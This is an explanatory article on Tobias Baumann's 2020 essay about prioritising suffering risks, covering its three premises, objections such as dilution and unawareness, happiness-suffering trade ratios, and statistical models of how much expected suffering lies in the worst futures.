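# Tobias Baumann's "Arguments for and against a focus on s-risks"

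## The essay and the structure of its argument

An s-risk, or "suffering risk", is a risk of suffering on an astronomical scale, vastly more than has existed on Earth so far. Tobias Baumann's *Arguments for and against a focus on s-risks* (2020) is a short essay in moral philosophy and cause prioritisation, which compares problems by how much good a person can do by working on each. Baumann considers whether people who want to do good should make preventing s-risks their main priority. He splits the case for this into three premises: that the long-run future matters most, that reducing severe suffering should come before other goals, and that the best way to reduce future suffering is to guard against the worst outcomes. He finds each premise plausible "but not unassailable" and endorses a moderate version of each. He concludes that s-risks deserve a moderate priority and that further work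 on them seems valuable, "but not orders of magnitude more valuable than other work".

Baumann founded the Center for Reducing Suffering (CRS), a small research organisation, with the writer Magnus Vinding. According to CRS's *Team* page, he previously worked as a quantitative trader at Jane Street Capital and as a researcher on cooperative AI at University College London. In September 2020 he answered questions on the Effective Altruism Forum, the discussion site of a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited resources. There he introduced CRS as a new organisation for finding out how best to reduce severe suffering, "taking into account all sentient beings". He had encountered suffering-focused arguments early, among German-speaking effective altruists, and they had resonated with him for reasons he could not fully explain.

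The essay followed on 21 October 2020, during the first year of the Center for Reducing Suffering (CRS). According to CRS's *2020 End-of-Year Fundraiser* (2020), the organisation had only recently begun to pay researchers and was seeking £60,000 to hire one or two people and cover about twelve months of running costs.

Baumann writes that most of the arguments are not novel. His contribution is to compile "an even-handed overview" of the ideas behind a focus on s-risks and of the reasons someone might reject it. The essay is therefore brief, and often gives a consideration one or two sentences and a link to a longer treatment. He had just co-founded an organisation to work on s-risks, so he is hardly neutral, but he shares some of the doubts he lists. When someone in the September thread asked for the most likely reason that s-risks are not worth working on, he replied that, moral disagreements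 aside, they might prove too unlikely, or too far off for anyone to affect now. He added that he might one day drop them as a top priority for either reason.

### What counts as an s-risk

Baumann spends little of the essay defining s-risks. Baumann's *S-risk FAQ* (2017) gives the working definition of an s-risk as an event that would cause astronomical amounts of suffering, "vastly exceeding" the total in Earth's history so far. *A typology of s-risks* (2018) adds that the amount would have to exceed current suffering by several orders of magnitude. A footnote to the 2020 essay sets a looser standard, requiring only that the relevant scenarios be significantly worse in expectation than, for example, the suffering of wild animals on Earth. Critics of the definition include Rozas (2023), in *Tobias Baumann, Avoiding the Worst*, a review of Baumann's later book.

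Factory farming is the easiest way to understand s-risks. Farms raise animals in miserable conditions because this is the cheapest way to meet the demand for meat. Hardly anyone involved wants the animals to suffer, but indifference and technical capacity are enough to cause it. Baumann (2017), in an introduction to the subject, asks the reader to imagine the same pattern with artificial minds. Suppose that software can become sentient and do useful work, and that its owners create it in enormous numbers. They might not care how it fares, or might not realise that it is sentient, just as many philosophers and scientists failed for thousands of years to recognise sentience in animals. If such an economy spread to other planets, far more beings could suffer than ever have in history. Baumann does not count today's farms as an s-risk that has already come about, because they share the structure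 of this scenario but not its scale.

Baumann calls an s-risk *incidental* when the suffering is a by-product of an efficient way to reach some other goal. For example, researchers might run vast numbers of experiments on simulated minds, or people might use such minds for violent entertainment. *Agential* s-risks arise when someone, such as a dictator with a malevolent personality, wants to cause harm. The motive could be sadism, hatred of an outgroup or a desire for revenge, and a war fought with advanced technology could involve all three. *Natural* s-risks involve no powerful agent. One example would be animals on many planets enduring the hunger, disease and predation that wild animals face on Earth. If humans had brought the animals there while making the planets habitable, Baumann would class the s-risk as incidental.

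Baumann worries least about natural s-risks, because nobody has observed alien life and he sees little reason to expect a new natural source of suffering on that scale. He also warns against taking the examples too seriously, because together they might account for only a small fraction of s-risks, and vivid scenarios tend to seem more representative than they are.

People often discuss s-risks alongside extinction risks, and the two are easy to confuse because both concern the long-term future. According to *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), extinction eliminates experience entirely, whereas an s-risk produces a future filled with terrible suffering. S-risks are harder to separate from *existential* risks, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom defines to include extinction and anything else that permanently and drastically curtails humanity's potential. In Baumann's FAQ, an empty universe is an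 existential catastrophe without astronomical suffering, while uncontrolled AI could involve both. A flourishing civilisation that relied on suffering computer processes would realise its potential, as some people understand it, and still contain an s-risk. Others would deny that such a civilisation had fulfilled any potential worth having, and would therefore count every s-risk as an existential risk.

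The distinction matters in practice because preventing extinction makes a long future more likely but does not determine whether that future will be good. Knutsson (2025), in *Ethical analysis of purported risks and disasters*, considers astronomical suffering and extinction together partly because measures against one risk may increase another.

### Three premises, three choices

The first premise, longtermism, is the view that our actions matter most for their effect on the very long-run future. Someone who cares about suffering but rejects longtermism would focus instead on beings who are alive now or soon will be, such as farmed and wild animals. In the September thread, Baumann pointed donors who wanted something less abstract than s-risk research to groups that help such animals, including Wild Animal Initiative and the Good Food Institute.

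Longtermism leaves the goal open. A person who accepts it and goes no further has several things to choose from, and Baumann lists some of them:

- ensuring that humanity survives
- achieving a "long reflection", a period in which humanity would work out its values before taking irreversible steps
- making a utopian future more probable
- improving the future by the lights of common-sense morality or of some compromise between value systems

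He notes that the last of these arguably includes a good deal of suffering reduction already.

Among such goals, the suffering focus gives priority to avoiding severe suffering or other large-scale harm. Baumann says the reasons for adopting it can be moral or empirical. A person may hold that suffering weighs more than happiness, or may have ordinary values but think the future likely enough to go badly that limiting the damage is the most effective thing to do. Prioritizing s-risks therefore does not require believing that only suffering matters.

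Someone who accepts both premises wants to reduce *expected suffering*. To calculate it, take each possible future, multiply the amount of suffering in it by its probability, and add up the results:

expected suffering = p₁S₁ + p₂S₂ + p₃S₃ + …

Here p is the probability of a future and S is the suffering it contains. One can reduce the total by making moderately bad futures milder, by shifting probability from them to futures with no suffering, or by making terrible futures less likely. The worst-case focus is the claim that the last option reduces the total most, and that work should therefore target those futures.

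Baumann says that a person who completely rejected that claim would try to make a future entirely free of suffering more likely. The best-known such proposal is the philosopher David Pearce's "hedonistic imperative", a programme for abolishing suffering through biotechnology. Work on moderately bad futures falls between the two positions.

Separating out this third premise may be the most useful thing about the essay's structure. Baumann observes that people who focus on s-risks hold it "at least implicitly", and he left it implicit himself in his 2017 introduction. There he argued that s-risks were plausibly a larger problem in expectation than *present-day* suffering, because their scope is far greater and their probability is not negligible. That comparison supports attention to the future, but it does not show that the worst futures deserve more attention than the middling ones, which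 may also hold a great deal of suffering and are more likely to happen.

### Matters of degree

Baumann asks readers to treat both their acceptance of each premise and the resulting priority of s-risks as matters of degree. He gives no rule for deriving the priority from the degree of acceptance, and doing so is difficult. Someone who was 60 per cent confident in each of the three premises, and treated them as independent, would be only about 22 per cent confident in all of them together. But a 22 per cent chance that the stakes are enormous could still justify a large effort. The word "moderate" in his conclusion therefore expresses an overall judgment rather than a calculated result.

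Baumann says some projects are robustly good across "many" scenarios and moral perspectives, though he does not say all. His examples are improving the political system and "reducing malevolence", by which he means keeping people with psychopathic, narcissistic or sadistic traits away from power. A cruel dictator harms people alive today, may start a war that threatens everyone, and in a technologically advanced world might inflict suffering on an astronomical scale. Someone can therefore support keeping such people out of office without settling any of the three premises.

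In the September thread, Baumann went further and wrote that "x-risk vs s-risk" is perhaps a false dichotomy, since there are far more ways to improve the long-term future than the phrase suggests. But the premises still matter when a project of this kind competes for money with one that serves a single goal, such as preventing extinction.

The 2020 verdict is more restrained than some other statements by Baumann and the Center for Reducing Suffering (CRS). In the 2017 introduction, Baumann wrote that people who want to help others effectively should consider reducing s-risks "a top priority", especially if they found the matter morally important or neglected. But he added in a footnote that he did not think the far future was many orders of magnitude more important than the present, so the change is mostly one of emphasis. CRS now describes s-risk reduction as its main priority on its *About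 us* page. This need not contradict the essay's verdict, since a few people can reasonably devote their careers to a problem that deserves only a moderate share of everyone's effort. CRS also starts from the aim of reducing suffering as much as it can, which many of the essay's readers will not share.

Baumann's essay describes no scenario in detail and leaves the examples to his other writings. Because reasoning about s-risks is abstract, he thinks the field needs proxies or *risk factors*, conditions such as conflict or powerful malevolent people that make many different s-risks more likely, before it can find tangible interventions. The essay discusses AI only in connection with artificial sentience, when he suggests that the growth of factory farming could be a blueprint for later catastrophes. His FAQ says more about AI, including the possibility that a superintelligent system might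 run simulations of people who suffer, but maintains that s-risks do not depend on AI. The Center for Reducing Suffering (CRS) has since moved closer to the topic. By the end of 2026, it had about three full-time staff and was trying to raise $100,000 to hire researchers in AI or space governance.

Baumann also does not estimate how probable an s-risk is. He argues only that the probability is unlikely to be so small that it cancels out the difference in scale. Two readers could accept that argument, give estimates that differ by a factor of a hundred, and so disagree widely about how much effort a moderate priority calls for.

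## The first two premises: the long-term future and the priority of suffering

Baumann bases longtermism on two claims. The first is that we have no reason to discount a sentient being's interests because of when it lives. The second is that beings alive now or in the coming decades are a tiny fraction of those we should expect to exist in the centuries and millennia ahead. If both are true, anyone who wants to help others as effectively as possible has a strong reason to consider how their actions affect those later beings.

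Baumann notes that someone who discounts the future can still be a longtermist if the rate is small enough. Suppose that the population stays constant and each year counts for 0.1 per cent less than the year before. The whole future then counts for as much as about 1,000 undiscounted years, and the next fifty years make up about 5 per cent of that total. At a rate of 2 per cent, the next fifty years make up almost two-thirds, and most of the case for longtermism disappears unless the population grows quickly.

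### Can anyone steer the long run?

According to Baumann, the main argument against a long-term focus is that we may be unable to influence distant outcomes in a predictably good way. A charity that distributes bed nets can count malaria cases and change its methods, but nobody alive today will learn whether a policy improved life in the year 3000. The uncertainty grows the further ahead we look.

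The long-term future is hard to influence partly because later people can reverse what we do. If each generation had a one-in-ten chance of undoing a reform, the reform would have about a 12 per cent chance of lasting twenty generations and almost none of lasting a hundred. The exception is a lock-in, an arrangement that later people cannot change, such as a permanent world government. Later people may also be better placed to solve their own problems, since they will know what those problems are. Someone who worried in 1900 about the treatment of artificial minds could have done very little about it. On this view, we have a comparative advantage in helping those alive now, at least if we can trust later generations to want to solve the problems we leave them.

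Baumann's remaining objection, dilution, goes to the heart of the matter, because it attacks the step from a larger future to larger stakes. Suppose that N people shape the future between them and that each adds an amount v to what is at stake. The total at stake is vN. If they all have equal influence, each controls a fraction 1/N of the outcome, so one person's expected effect is:

vN × 1/N = v

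N cancels out because a future with a trillion times as many people has a trillion times as much at stake, but each person has a trillionth of the influence over it. On this argument, long-term work still has value, but the size of the future no longer makes it more valuable, which was the reason for preferring it to helping people today.

As Baumann says, the cancellation holds only if the many future individuals make their own decisions. This condition matters a good deal for s-risks because the victims in many of the scenarios have no say. Farmed animals do not vote or run companies, and sentient software might not either. If there are a thousand sufferers for every decision-maker, one person's expected effect is 1,000v. But animals already outnumber the people who decide their fate, so work on behalf of today's animals gets a similar multiplier. Long-term work gains an advantage from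 this only if the ratio of victims to decision-makers rises.

Baumann replies that not all generations have equal influence. If the future is long, almost everyone who ever lives will come after us, and we can influence them but not the reverse. The present population is also a bottleneck, a small group compared with an interstellar civilisation, through which everything later must pass. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose 10²⁰ people shape the future in total, and the eight billion alive today settle just one millionth of the outcome. Each of us would then have about 12,500 times the influence that an equal split would give.

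So the exact cancellation is fragile, but the reply does not show that our influence is useful. Coming early gives a person causal influence, but longtermism requires influence that people can direct toward a chosen outcome. A farmer 5,000 years ago also came before nearly everyone, and lived in a much smaller population. The farmer's choices have probably affected who is alive today, but the farmer could not have foreseen how.

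Baumann therefore suggests saving and investing money to spend when better opportunities arise, a strategy known as patient philanthropy. He thinks building influence over a long period, through investments and the growth of a movement, may even be easier than changing rigid institutions at short notice. At a real return of 3 per cent, a fund would grow about 370-fold in 200 years. With a 1 per cent annual risk of confiscation or capture by people with other aims, the expected growth would be about 50-fold, and with a 3 per cent risk there would be none. The fund must also grow faster than the world economy to increase its share of influence. Saving is a good answer to the objection that later people will know more, provided the heirs still share the founder's goals, but it is a much weaker answer to the problem of dilution.

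Baumann also proposes a middle course, improving the state of civilisation one or two centuries from now and hoping that this "translates to better outcomes in the very long term". We know something about which institutions tend to last a century or two. The hope that the benefits will last longer is the weakest part of the proposal, because they could still be reversed later.

### Consequences nobody has thought of

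Baumann's objections mostly reduce the good that a longtermist can expect to do. A more recent objection questions whether the expected effect is good at all. Jim Buhler's *Discussions of Longtermism should focus on the problem of Unawareness* (October 2025), listed on the Effective Altruism Forum's *S-risk* page, concerns possibilities that have not occurred to us. Someone who rolls a die knows the six possible results, but a longtermist does not know all the possible results of an action. Buhler argues that the unknown ones may well decide whether the action does more good than harm.

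In his example, a donor named Lola is considering a campaign for large-scale solar geoengineering. Its long-run value depends on how it would affect wars over resources, the resilience of ecosystems and the chance of various catastrophes, through mechanisms that nobody understands and some that nobody has imagined. She cannot assume that the unknown effects cancel out. The history of technological interventions suggests that unforeseen harms tend to outweigh unforeseen benefits. But people may notice reasons against acting more readily than reasons for it, which would make the unknown considerations more favourable than the known ones. She has no principled way to weigh these two points.

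The philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill, who defend longtermism, have suggested putting all the unimagined outcomes into one "catch-all" category and giving it a probability and a value. Buhler replies that any precise value would be arbitrary. He also doubts that patient philanthropy, which leaves resources to our descendants, avoids the problem. If we cannot tell whether their existence will do more good than harm, we cannot tell whether making them richer is good.

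Work on s-risks faces the same problem, because almost anything that makes a terrible lock-in less likely also changes the odds of extinction and of much else. Focusing on the next two centuries helps if one cares about them for their own sake, but not if one cares about them mainly for their effect on the far future.

The objection's reach depends on who bears the burden of proof. Buhler places it on longtermists, and concedes that he cannot show that no evidence would ever be good enough. A longtermist could reply that people reasonably act under unawareness all the time. Buhler answers that ordinary goals, such as curing a headache, are so narrow that the unknown effects don't matter, whereas an impartial longtermist has to count them all. This is a good answer, and it makes a moderate longtermism, which also gives weight to nearer effects, easier to defend than a strong one.

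### How much suffering weighs

A longtermist still has to choose between reducing suffering and the rival aims on Baumann's list: survival, a long reflection, a utopian future, or a compromise between value systems. MacAskill (2025) has since become a prominent advocate of the utopian aim in *Better Futures*, where he separates it from survival. He wants to make the futures in which humanity survives truly great.

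Baumann divides the choice into a moral question and an empirical one. The moral question is how much weight to give severe suffering compared with other goals, such as creating happy lives or making well-off people happier. On some views, the moral question alone settles the choice. On an Epicurean view, wellbeing consists in the absence of suffering, so there is nothing to weigh against reducing suffering. On a *lexical* view, sufficiently severe suffering takes priority over any amount of happiness.

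But s-risks can be a priority without either view. Baumann (2020), in *AMA*, his question-and-answer thread on the forum, said that a finite but fairly high "trade ratio" between happiness and suffering can be enough. The Asymmetry in population ethics can also support the priority. It holds that we have a moral reason not to create miserable lives but none to create happy ones. Since nearly everyone in a vast future does not exist yet, most of the possible happiness would then give us no reason to bring that future about, while the possible misery would still count against it. The Center for Reducing Suffering's *On purported positive goods outweighing suffering* describes another position, held by the philosopher Clark Wolf, who accepts that pleasure is good in itself but denies that it can cancel out pain.

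The *AMA* thread also shows how strange the stronger views can seem. Sebastian Schwiecker was puzzled by a poll in which Baumann and Magnus Vinding had answered that no amount of happiness could make up for one day of drowning in lava. He pointed out that people constantly trade happiness against suffering, for instance when they drink and expect a hangover. Baumann replied that his answer was about trades he would make for himself, and that he would probably have answered differently if the poll had asked about one minute. Vinding mentioned a small online survey by the researcher Brian Tomasik, in which more than 40 per cent of respondents said they would refuse to burn for one minute in exchange for any number of extra happy years. Vinding called the survey unrepresentative, and it is weak evidence, but it suggests that the refusal is not limited to a few effective altruists.

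Aaron Bergman, in *Utilitarians Should Accept that Some Suffering Cannot be "Offset"* (October 2025), argues that utilitarianism allows such a refusal. He points out that adding up welfare, as utilitarians do, does not imply that enough happiness can make up for any suffering, though most utilitarians assume it does. One could describe each world with two numbers, the first for episodes of catastrophic suffering and the second for ordinary welfare, and rank worlds by the first number, using the second only to break ties. Worlds can still be added together and ranked this way, but no gain in ordinary welfare makes up for one more catastrophic episode.

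That shows the view is coherent. To argue that it is true, Bergman asks readers to imagine living through everyone's experiences in turn, and to consider whether they would accept seventy years of the worst conceivable torture in exchange for any amount of bliss afterwards. He would refuse. Commenters on the forum objected that this implies a threshold between two almost identical levels of suffering, and that Bergman would have to accept a trillion lives just below it to spare one person an hour above it. He answered that the experiences on either side might feel very different after all, but admitted that the exchange had moved him somewhat towards thinking his stronger claim was wrong.

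*The weight of suffering* (2022), a working paper from Oxford's Global Priorities Institute, reaches a similar conclusion from general principles. Its argument has, roughly, two premises. The first is that adding any population of happy people makes the world worse if enough lives that are slightly not worth living are added with them. The second is that some lives are so terrible that a population of them is worse than any number of these slightly bad lives. Replacing the slightly bad lives with the terrible ones therefore makes the world worse still, so no happy population can compensate for the terrible lives. A classical utilitarian will reject the second premise, because enough small harms must eventually add up to more than a large one. Thoughtful people seem to differ on whether the second premise or this claim about small harms is harder to believe.

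### The N-ratio, the E-ratio and marginal effort

Baumann borrows two quantities from David Althaus, a researcher at the Center on Long-Term Risk, to separate the moral question from the empirical one. The *N-ratio* (N for normative) is how much weight a person gives to suffering relative to happiness. The *E-ratio* (E for empirical) is how much happiness that person expects the future to contain relative to suffering. If E is larger than N, the future is good on balance according to that person's values and expectations. Either a high N-ratio (suffering-focused values) or a low E-ratio (pessimism about the future) can therefore lead someone to focus on s-risks.

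Suppose that E is 10 and N is 3. For every unit of suffering, which counts as 3, the future holds 10 units of happiness, so it comes out well ahead. It is tempting to conclude that this person should work on making sure that the future happens. In a footnote, Baumann resists the inference. He thinks that asking how much happiness and suffering the future contains primes people to treat extinction risk as the default cause, when they should be asking what additional effort can achieve. Say that one unit of effort can either remove 1 unit of suffering or create 2 units of happiness:

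- removing suffering: 1 × 3 = 3
- creating happiness: 2 × 1 = 2

Reducing suffering is better by 3 to 2, even though the future is good. More generally, if a unit of effort can either remove *s* units of suffering or create *h* units of happiness, reducing suffering is better whenever N is greater than *h*/*s*. The E-ratio does not appear in this condition. It still matters for deciding whether to prevent extinction, because that affects all the happiness and suffering at once. It may also matter indirectly, since a future with little suffering leaves little to remove.

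Nobody knows *h*/*s*. If the ratio were 2, quite ordinary values would favour work on suffering. Lukas Gloor, whose *Cause prioritization for downside-focused value systems* (2018) is the source of a model that Baumann uses for his third premise, thinks the ratio is much less favourable to such work. In a comment on his essay, he put the cut-off "very roughly at around 100" for extreme suffering against extreme happiness. He thinks someone who gives suffering less weight than that should mainly try to bring about good futures. He had written "100 or maybe 1,000" in the essay to be cautious, and he warned that happiness and suffering have no proper units.

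Jonas Vollmer, another participant in the *AMA* thread, gave a possible reason for the high figure. Most suffering-focused effective altruists he knew accepted that AI-powered space colonisation had a small chance of producing futures highly optimised for happiness, and that on many moral views this chance dominates the expected value of the future. Someone who doubts that extra effort can do much to bring about such futures would choose a lower cut-off.

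### Grounds for optimism and pessimism

Baumann gives three reasons to expect a good future. Technology should make it easier to get what we want without causing suffering. Many people try to do good, while few people other than malevolent actors want to do harm. And the world has improved on many measures.

He regards all this as only weak evidence, because the future is so uncertain. He adds that pessimism becomes more plausible once we consider nonhuman animals, and points to the rapid growth of factory farming in recent decades. That growth bears on all three points: better technology brought more suffering, the absence of ill will did not prevent it, and the usual measures of progress, such as income and life expectancy, leave the animals out. Baumann allows that cultured meat may make factory farms obsolete within a century, but he thinks the fact that they arose at all is a bad sign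 for artificial sentience. However, one precedent cannot establish a trend. Farmers did not choose whether animals could suffer, whereas the designers of artificial minds might be able to leave out that capacity if they knew how and cared enough.

Crawford (2024), in *Should we expect the future to be good?*, examines a more ambitious case for optimism, which the AI researcher Paul Christiano made in 2013. Christiano expects people who care about the long-run future to have the most influence over it. If their values are only modestly worse than his own, the future should go well. Crawford tests this with the replicator equation, which biologists use to describe how strategies spread through a population:

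rate of change of a group's share = share × (group's propagation rate − average rate)

If the population contains only well-meaning longtermists and people with short-term aims, and the longtermists always spread faster, their share approaches 100 per cent. Crawford then adds fanatics, who also care intensely about the future. The well-meaning longtermists start at 1 per cent of the population with a propagation rate of 1.5, the fanatics start at 0.2 per cent with a rate of 1.8, and everyone else has a rate of 1. The well-meaning group's share grows to just over 20 per cent and then shrinks, while the fanatics' share keeps growing.

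Crawford picked these rates for illustration, and he admits that no fanatical group is likely to keep such an advantage forever. The model shows only that Christiano's conclusion depends on who spreads fastest, which nobody can predict. Crawford adds that scrupulous people may hesitate to take drastic steps, while someone with purely short-term aims may reshape institutions without considering the consequences. He is deeply uncertain about whether the future will be good, which is as much a problem for a confident pessimist as for Christiano. His uncertainty supports Baumann's claim that the evidence for optimism is weak, but it doesn't support a low E-ratio.

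### Moral and factual disagreement

On 8 September 2020, Baumann answered a question in the *AMA* thread about what divides longtermists who prioritise s-risks from those who prioritise existential risks. He thought moral and factual disagreements both played a significant part, but guessed that the moral ones mattered more. He said many people who prioritise suffering accept some of the arguments for optimism, though not extreme versions such as a ratio of a million to one. He also thought that s-risks would probably not be a top priority for someone with his own factual beliefs and MacAskill's values, though they would still deserve some concern.

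Baumann correctly says in the essay that enough pessimism would lead even people with ordinary values to focus on large-scale harm. But he says in the thread that he is not that pessimistic, so for readers who share his view of the facts, the second premise depends largely on their values.

Later remarks from MacAskill's side fit this diagnosis. In the *Better futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse*, Moorhouse explained that the *Better Futures* series leaves out negative futures to keep its argument focused. He and MacAskill do not consider such futures very unlikely in absolute terms, nor do they think they should be ignored. Facts and values are not always easy to separate, though. Another participant in Baumann's thread suspected that people who worry about s-risks also tend to care more about animals. That could reflect a belief about which animals are sentient, a judgment about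 how much their suffering matters, or both.

Knutsson addresses the conflict between preventing extinction and preventing s-risks without using an exchange rate between happiness and suffering. He starts from the ethics of risk, where it matters who bears a risk, whether they consented and who stands to gain. A driver who speeds to hospital to spare an injured passenger chronic pain slightly endangers pedestrians, but this seems justified. It would not be justified to endanger them in the same way just to make someone's pleasure more intense. Knutsson calls a gain that does not reduce anything bad a *pure benefit*, and he thinks it is especially hard to justify exposing people to extreme suffering for one.

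The happiness of people who do not yet exist may be a pure benefit. If it is, we need a strong justification for making a vast future more likely when some of those in it may suffer terribly. Preventing extinction also protects people who are already alive, so it is not only a pure benefit, and the driving case offers less guidance about it. Knutsson concludes that people should generally pursue only measures against extinction that also reduce, or at least do not increase, the risk of severe suffering on a large scale. Helping victims of war in ways that prevent further conflict would qualify. A measure that only helped civilisation recover after a collapse might not, because Gloor suspects that it would make space colonisation more likely under worse conditions than today's.

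## The third premise: concentrating on the worst outcomes

Someone who wants to reduce suffering in the long-run future still has to decide which possible futures to work on. Baumann compares three:

- a future with no severe suffering, thanks to advanced technology and better moral standards
- a future with about as much suffering as now, in which factory farms or their equivalents persist and wild animals get too little help
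- a future with suffering on an astronomical scale

Baumann concentrates on astronomical suffering mainly because a very bad future could contain far more suffering than the present, horrible as current suffering is. He expects a future moral catastrophe to exceed anything so far by many orders of magnitude. He adds that this does not require space colonisation, since Earth alone could hold vast numbers of sentient beings.

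### Working through the three futures

Baumann adapted the three futures from Gloor's 2018 essay. Gloor supposes a 10 per cent chance of "business as usual", in which life on Earth goes on as it is, and a 10 per cent chance of astronomical suffering. He thinks that reducing the risk of astronomical suffering by even one percentage point would be worth vastly more than turning every business-as-usual future into a paradise.

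To see how bad the astronomical future has to be for this to hold, let business as usual contain 1 unit of suffering and the astronomical future *k* units. The expected suffering saved is:

- turning all business as usual into paradise: 0.1 × 1 = 0.1
- moving one percentage point from astronomical suffering to business as usual: 0.01 × (*k* − 1)

The two are equal when *k* is 11. If *k* is a million, moving the percentage point saves about 10,000 units, or 100,000 times as much as creating paradise.

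Gloor chose the 10 per cent figures for illustration, and the result also holds for much lower ones. If the chance of astronomical suffering were only 0.1 per cent and someone reduced it by a tenth, they would still save about 100 units when *k* is a million.

Tractability is a bigger problem. Suppose the same effort could either shift a probability of *a* from astronomical suffering to business as usual, or shift a probability of *b* from business as usual to paradise. Working on the worst case is better if *a*(*k* − 1) is greater than *b*. If *k* is a million, *b* would have to be about a million times as large as *a* for working towards paradise to be better. Baumann allows in a footnote that s-risks could be far less tractable than suffering on smaller scales, but a factor of a million seems large enough to allow for that.

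This is less reassuring than it looks, because *a* is a net effect. Someone who pushes the probability in the right direction 51 per cent of the time and the wrong direction 49 per cent of the time achieves a fiftieth of what they would if they were always right. Someone who has no idea which direction is more likely cannot assign *a* a value, so a large *k* does not help. Buhler's objection about unforeseen consequences therefore applies here too, even when the stakes are large.

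In *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks*, DiGiovanni gives a reason to think that *b* is also small. If nothing goes terribly wrong, future people may abolish the familiar kinds of suffering without our help, because they will have the technology and the will. He cites improvements in health and the prospect of cultivated meat. Abolishing suffering would then be less urgent than preventing a lock-in. He is less sure that future people will help wild animals unless someone argues for it now, so the argument is stronger for disease and poverty than for predation.

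The model also leaves out everything between today's level of suffering and the astronomical level. If today's level is one unit, a 50 per cent chance of a future with 100 times as much suffering would add 50 units to the expected total, while a one-in-100,000 chance of a future with a million times as much would add only 10. Whether the worst futures dominate the total therefore depends on the whole range of outcomes.

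### Extreme outcome dominance

The essay's third premise rests on Baumann's *Is most expected suffering due to worst-case outcomes?*, which examines the idea that the worst outcomes dominate expected suffering. He calls this the *extreme outcome dominance hypothesis*. To make it precise, suppose all possible futures are ranked by how much suffering they contain, and the worst are grouped together until their probabilities add up to 1 per cent. The group's share is its expected suffering divided by the expected suffering in all futures. The hypothesis might mean that the worst 1 per cent accounts for more than half of the total, or that the worst 5 per cent accounts for more than 80 per cent, though Baumann says that any such threshold is arbitrary.

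He also suggests the Gini coefficient, which economists use to measure income inequality. It would be 0 if every future contained the same amount of suffering, and approaches 1 as suffering becomes concentrated in a tiny fraction of futures. Baumann proposes that the hypothesis could require a coefficient of at least 0.75. The coefficient for global income is between 0.61 and 0.68.

How unequal the distribution is depends on what one ranks. If one ranks futures by the suffering they would actually contain, the distribution may be extremely unequal just because we don't know how big the universe is or whether we live in a simulation. Baumann thinks this inequality is of little use in deciding what to do. He prefers to rank states of the world at some later point by how much suffering we should expect from each, given what we don't know now. These states are described by such things as who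 holds power and how well they cooperate. Ranking them this way averages over the big unknowns and makes the distribution less extreme.

Baumann then considers several common statistical distributions. A normal distribution, which results from adding many independent factors, is not dominated by its extremes. An exponential distribution has a Gini coefficient of 0.5. A log-normal distribution results from multiplying independent factors. Its coefficient rises with σ, a measure of how widely the logarithm of the outcome varies, from 0.52 when σ is 1 to 0.84 when σ is 2. A Pareto distribution can also be very unequal if its index is close to 1. Some distributions would therefore support the hypothesis, but he does not find them particularly common.

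Baumann also considers real examples and concludes that common sense moderately supports focusing on the worst outcomes. War deaths appear to follow a Pareto distribution, which makes it plausible to concentrate on preventing the worst wars. Researchers often model natural disasters with heavy-tailed distributions too, yet hardly anyone plans for an earthquake that kills half the population. Murder is far worse than theft, and police forces spend a significant part of their budgets, but not all, on the worst crimes.

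Baumann looks for reasons why future suffering might be different and finds no strong ones. Most futures may contain almost no suffering compared with what is physically possible, which leaves room for some to be enormously worse than others. But the death tolls of wars also span many orders of magnitude. Researchers have described specific ways in which extreme suffering could come about, such as one powerful agent threatening another, but Baumann thinks it very unlikely that anyone will carry out such threats on a large scale. He is also unsure whether a single source dominates the suffering humans cause today. Industrial fishing and insect farming may be comparable to factory farming, which many people name as the main source.

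Baumann therefore recommends giving a significant fraction of resources to worst cases and the rest to other outcomes. He says a log-normal distribution seems plausible because future suffering may be the product of many independent factors, such as the degree of conflict and the values of those in power. He does not estimate the distribution's σ.

### How much depends on σ

Baumann stops there, but one can take his model further. In a log-normal distribution, the worst 1 per cent of futures holds a share Φ(σ − 2.33) of expected suffering, where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The following figures come from that formula, its equivalent for the worst 5 per cent, and the formula for the Gini coefficient:

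| σ | Gini coefficient | Share of the worst 1% | Share of the worst 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.52 | 9% | 26% |
| 2 | 0.84 | 37% | 64% |
| 3 | 0.97 | 75% | 91% |

When σ is 2, the hypothesis easily passes Baumann's Gini test but fails his other two. When σ is 3, it passes all three.

Baumann doubts that expected suffering varies by more than about six orders of magnitude between world states, which allows a rough estimate of σ. If that range covers three standard deviations on either side of the middle, σ is about 2.3. If it covers only the central 95 per cent of cases, σ is about 3.5. These values put the share of the worst 1 per cent between 49 and 88 per cent, a good deal more than "moderate" suggests. A range of four orders of magnitude would put it between 21 and 51 per cent.

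However, these percentages include futures beyond the stated range, because a log-normal distribution has no upper limit. When σ is 3.5, the worst one in 4,300 futures account for half of the expected suffering. If six orders of magnitude is instead a hard limit and everything outside it is cut off, the share of the worst 1 per cent falls to between 25 and 35 per cent. Baumann's moderate verdict is then reasonable. It is too cautious if there are rare futures well outside the range he has in mind, which are the futures people know least about.

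The share of expected suffering in the worst outcomes also depends on whether the factors are independent. With four independent factors, each with a σ of 1, the combined σ is 2 and the worst 1 per cent of outcomes holds 37 per cent of expected suffering. But a malevolent ruler probably makes conflict more likely, and conflict may bring such rulers to power. If each pair of factors has a correlation of 0.3, the combined σ rises to almost 2.8 and the share to about two-thirds. *Addressing challenges for s-risk reduction*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes the same effect without the mathematics, saying that risk factors probably compound, so the worst s-risks would occur where several coincide. It recommends keeping many risk factors at fairly safe levels over trying to eliminate any one of them.

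### Fat tails and broad strategies

Even if a small fraction of futures holds most of the expected suffering, it doesn't follow that we should work out what those futures are and prevent them one by one. Vinding explains why in the Center for Reducing Suffering's *On fat-tailed distributions and s-risks*.

A distribution can have a fat tail without most of the total coming from a tiny fraction of cases. In the United States in 2019, the top 1 per cent of earners received about 6 per cent of all income, and the top 20 per cent received half. Wealth is more concentrated. In 2007, the richest 1 per cent owned 35 per cent of it, while the poorest 60 per cent owned less than 5 per cent. If future suffering were distributed like this, it would make sense to ignore the mildest scenarios, but that is a much weaker conclusion than that we should concentrate on a handful of the worst.

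Even a very small fraction may contain many different things. In a well-known collection of American English texts, 135 words, or 0.27 per cent of the vocabulary, make up half of all the words used. Someone who tried to prevent 135 different sources of suffering would not have a narrow focus in the ordinary sense. The number should not carry much weight, however, because scenarios are harder to separate and count than words. One person might count war between space-faring powers as one scenario and another might count it as fifty. Strategy depends on whether one measure works against many scenarios.

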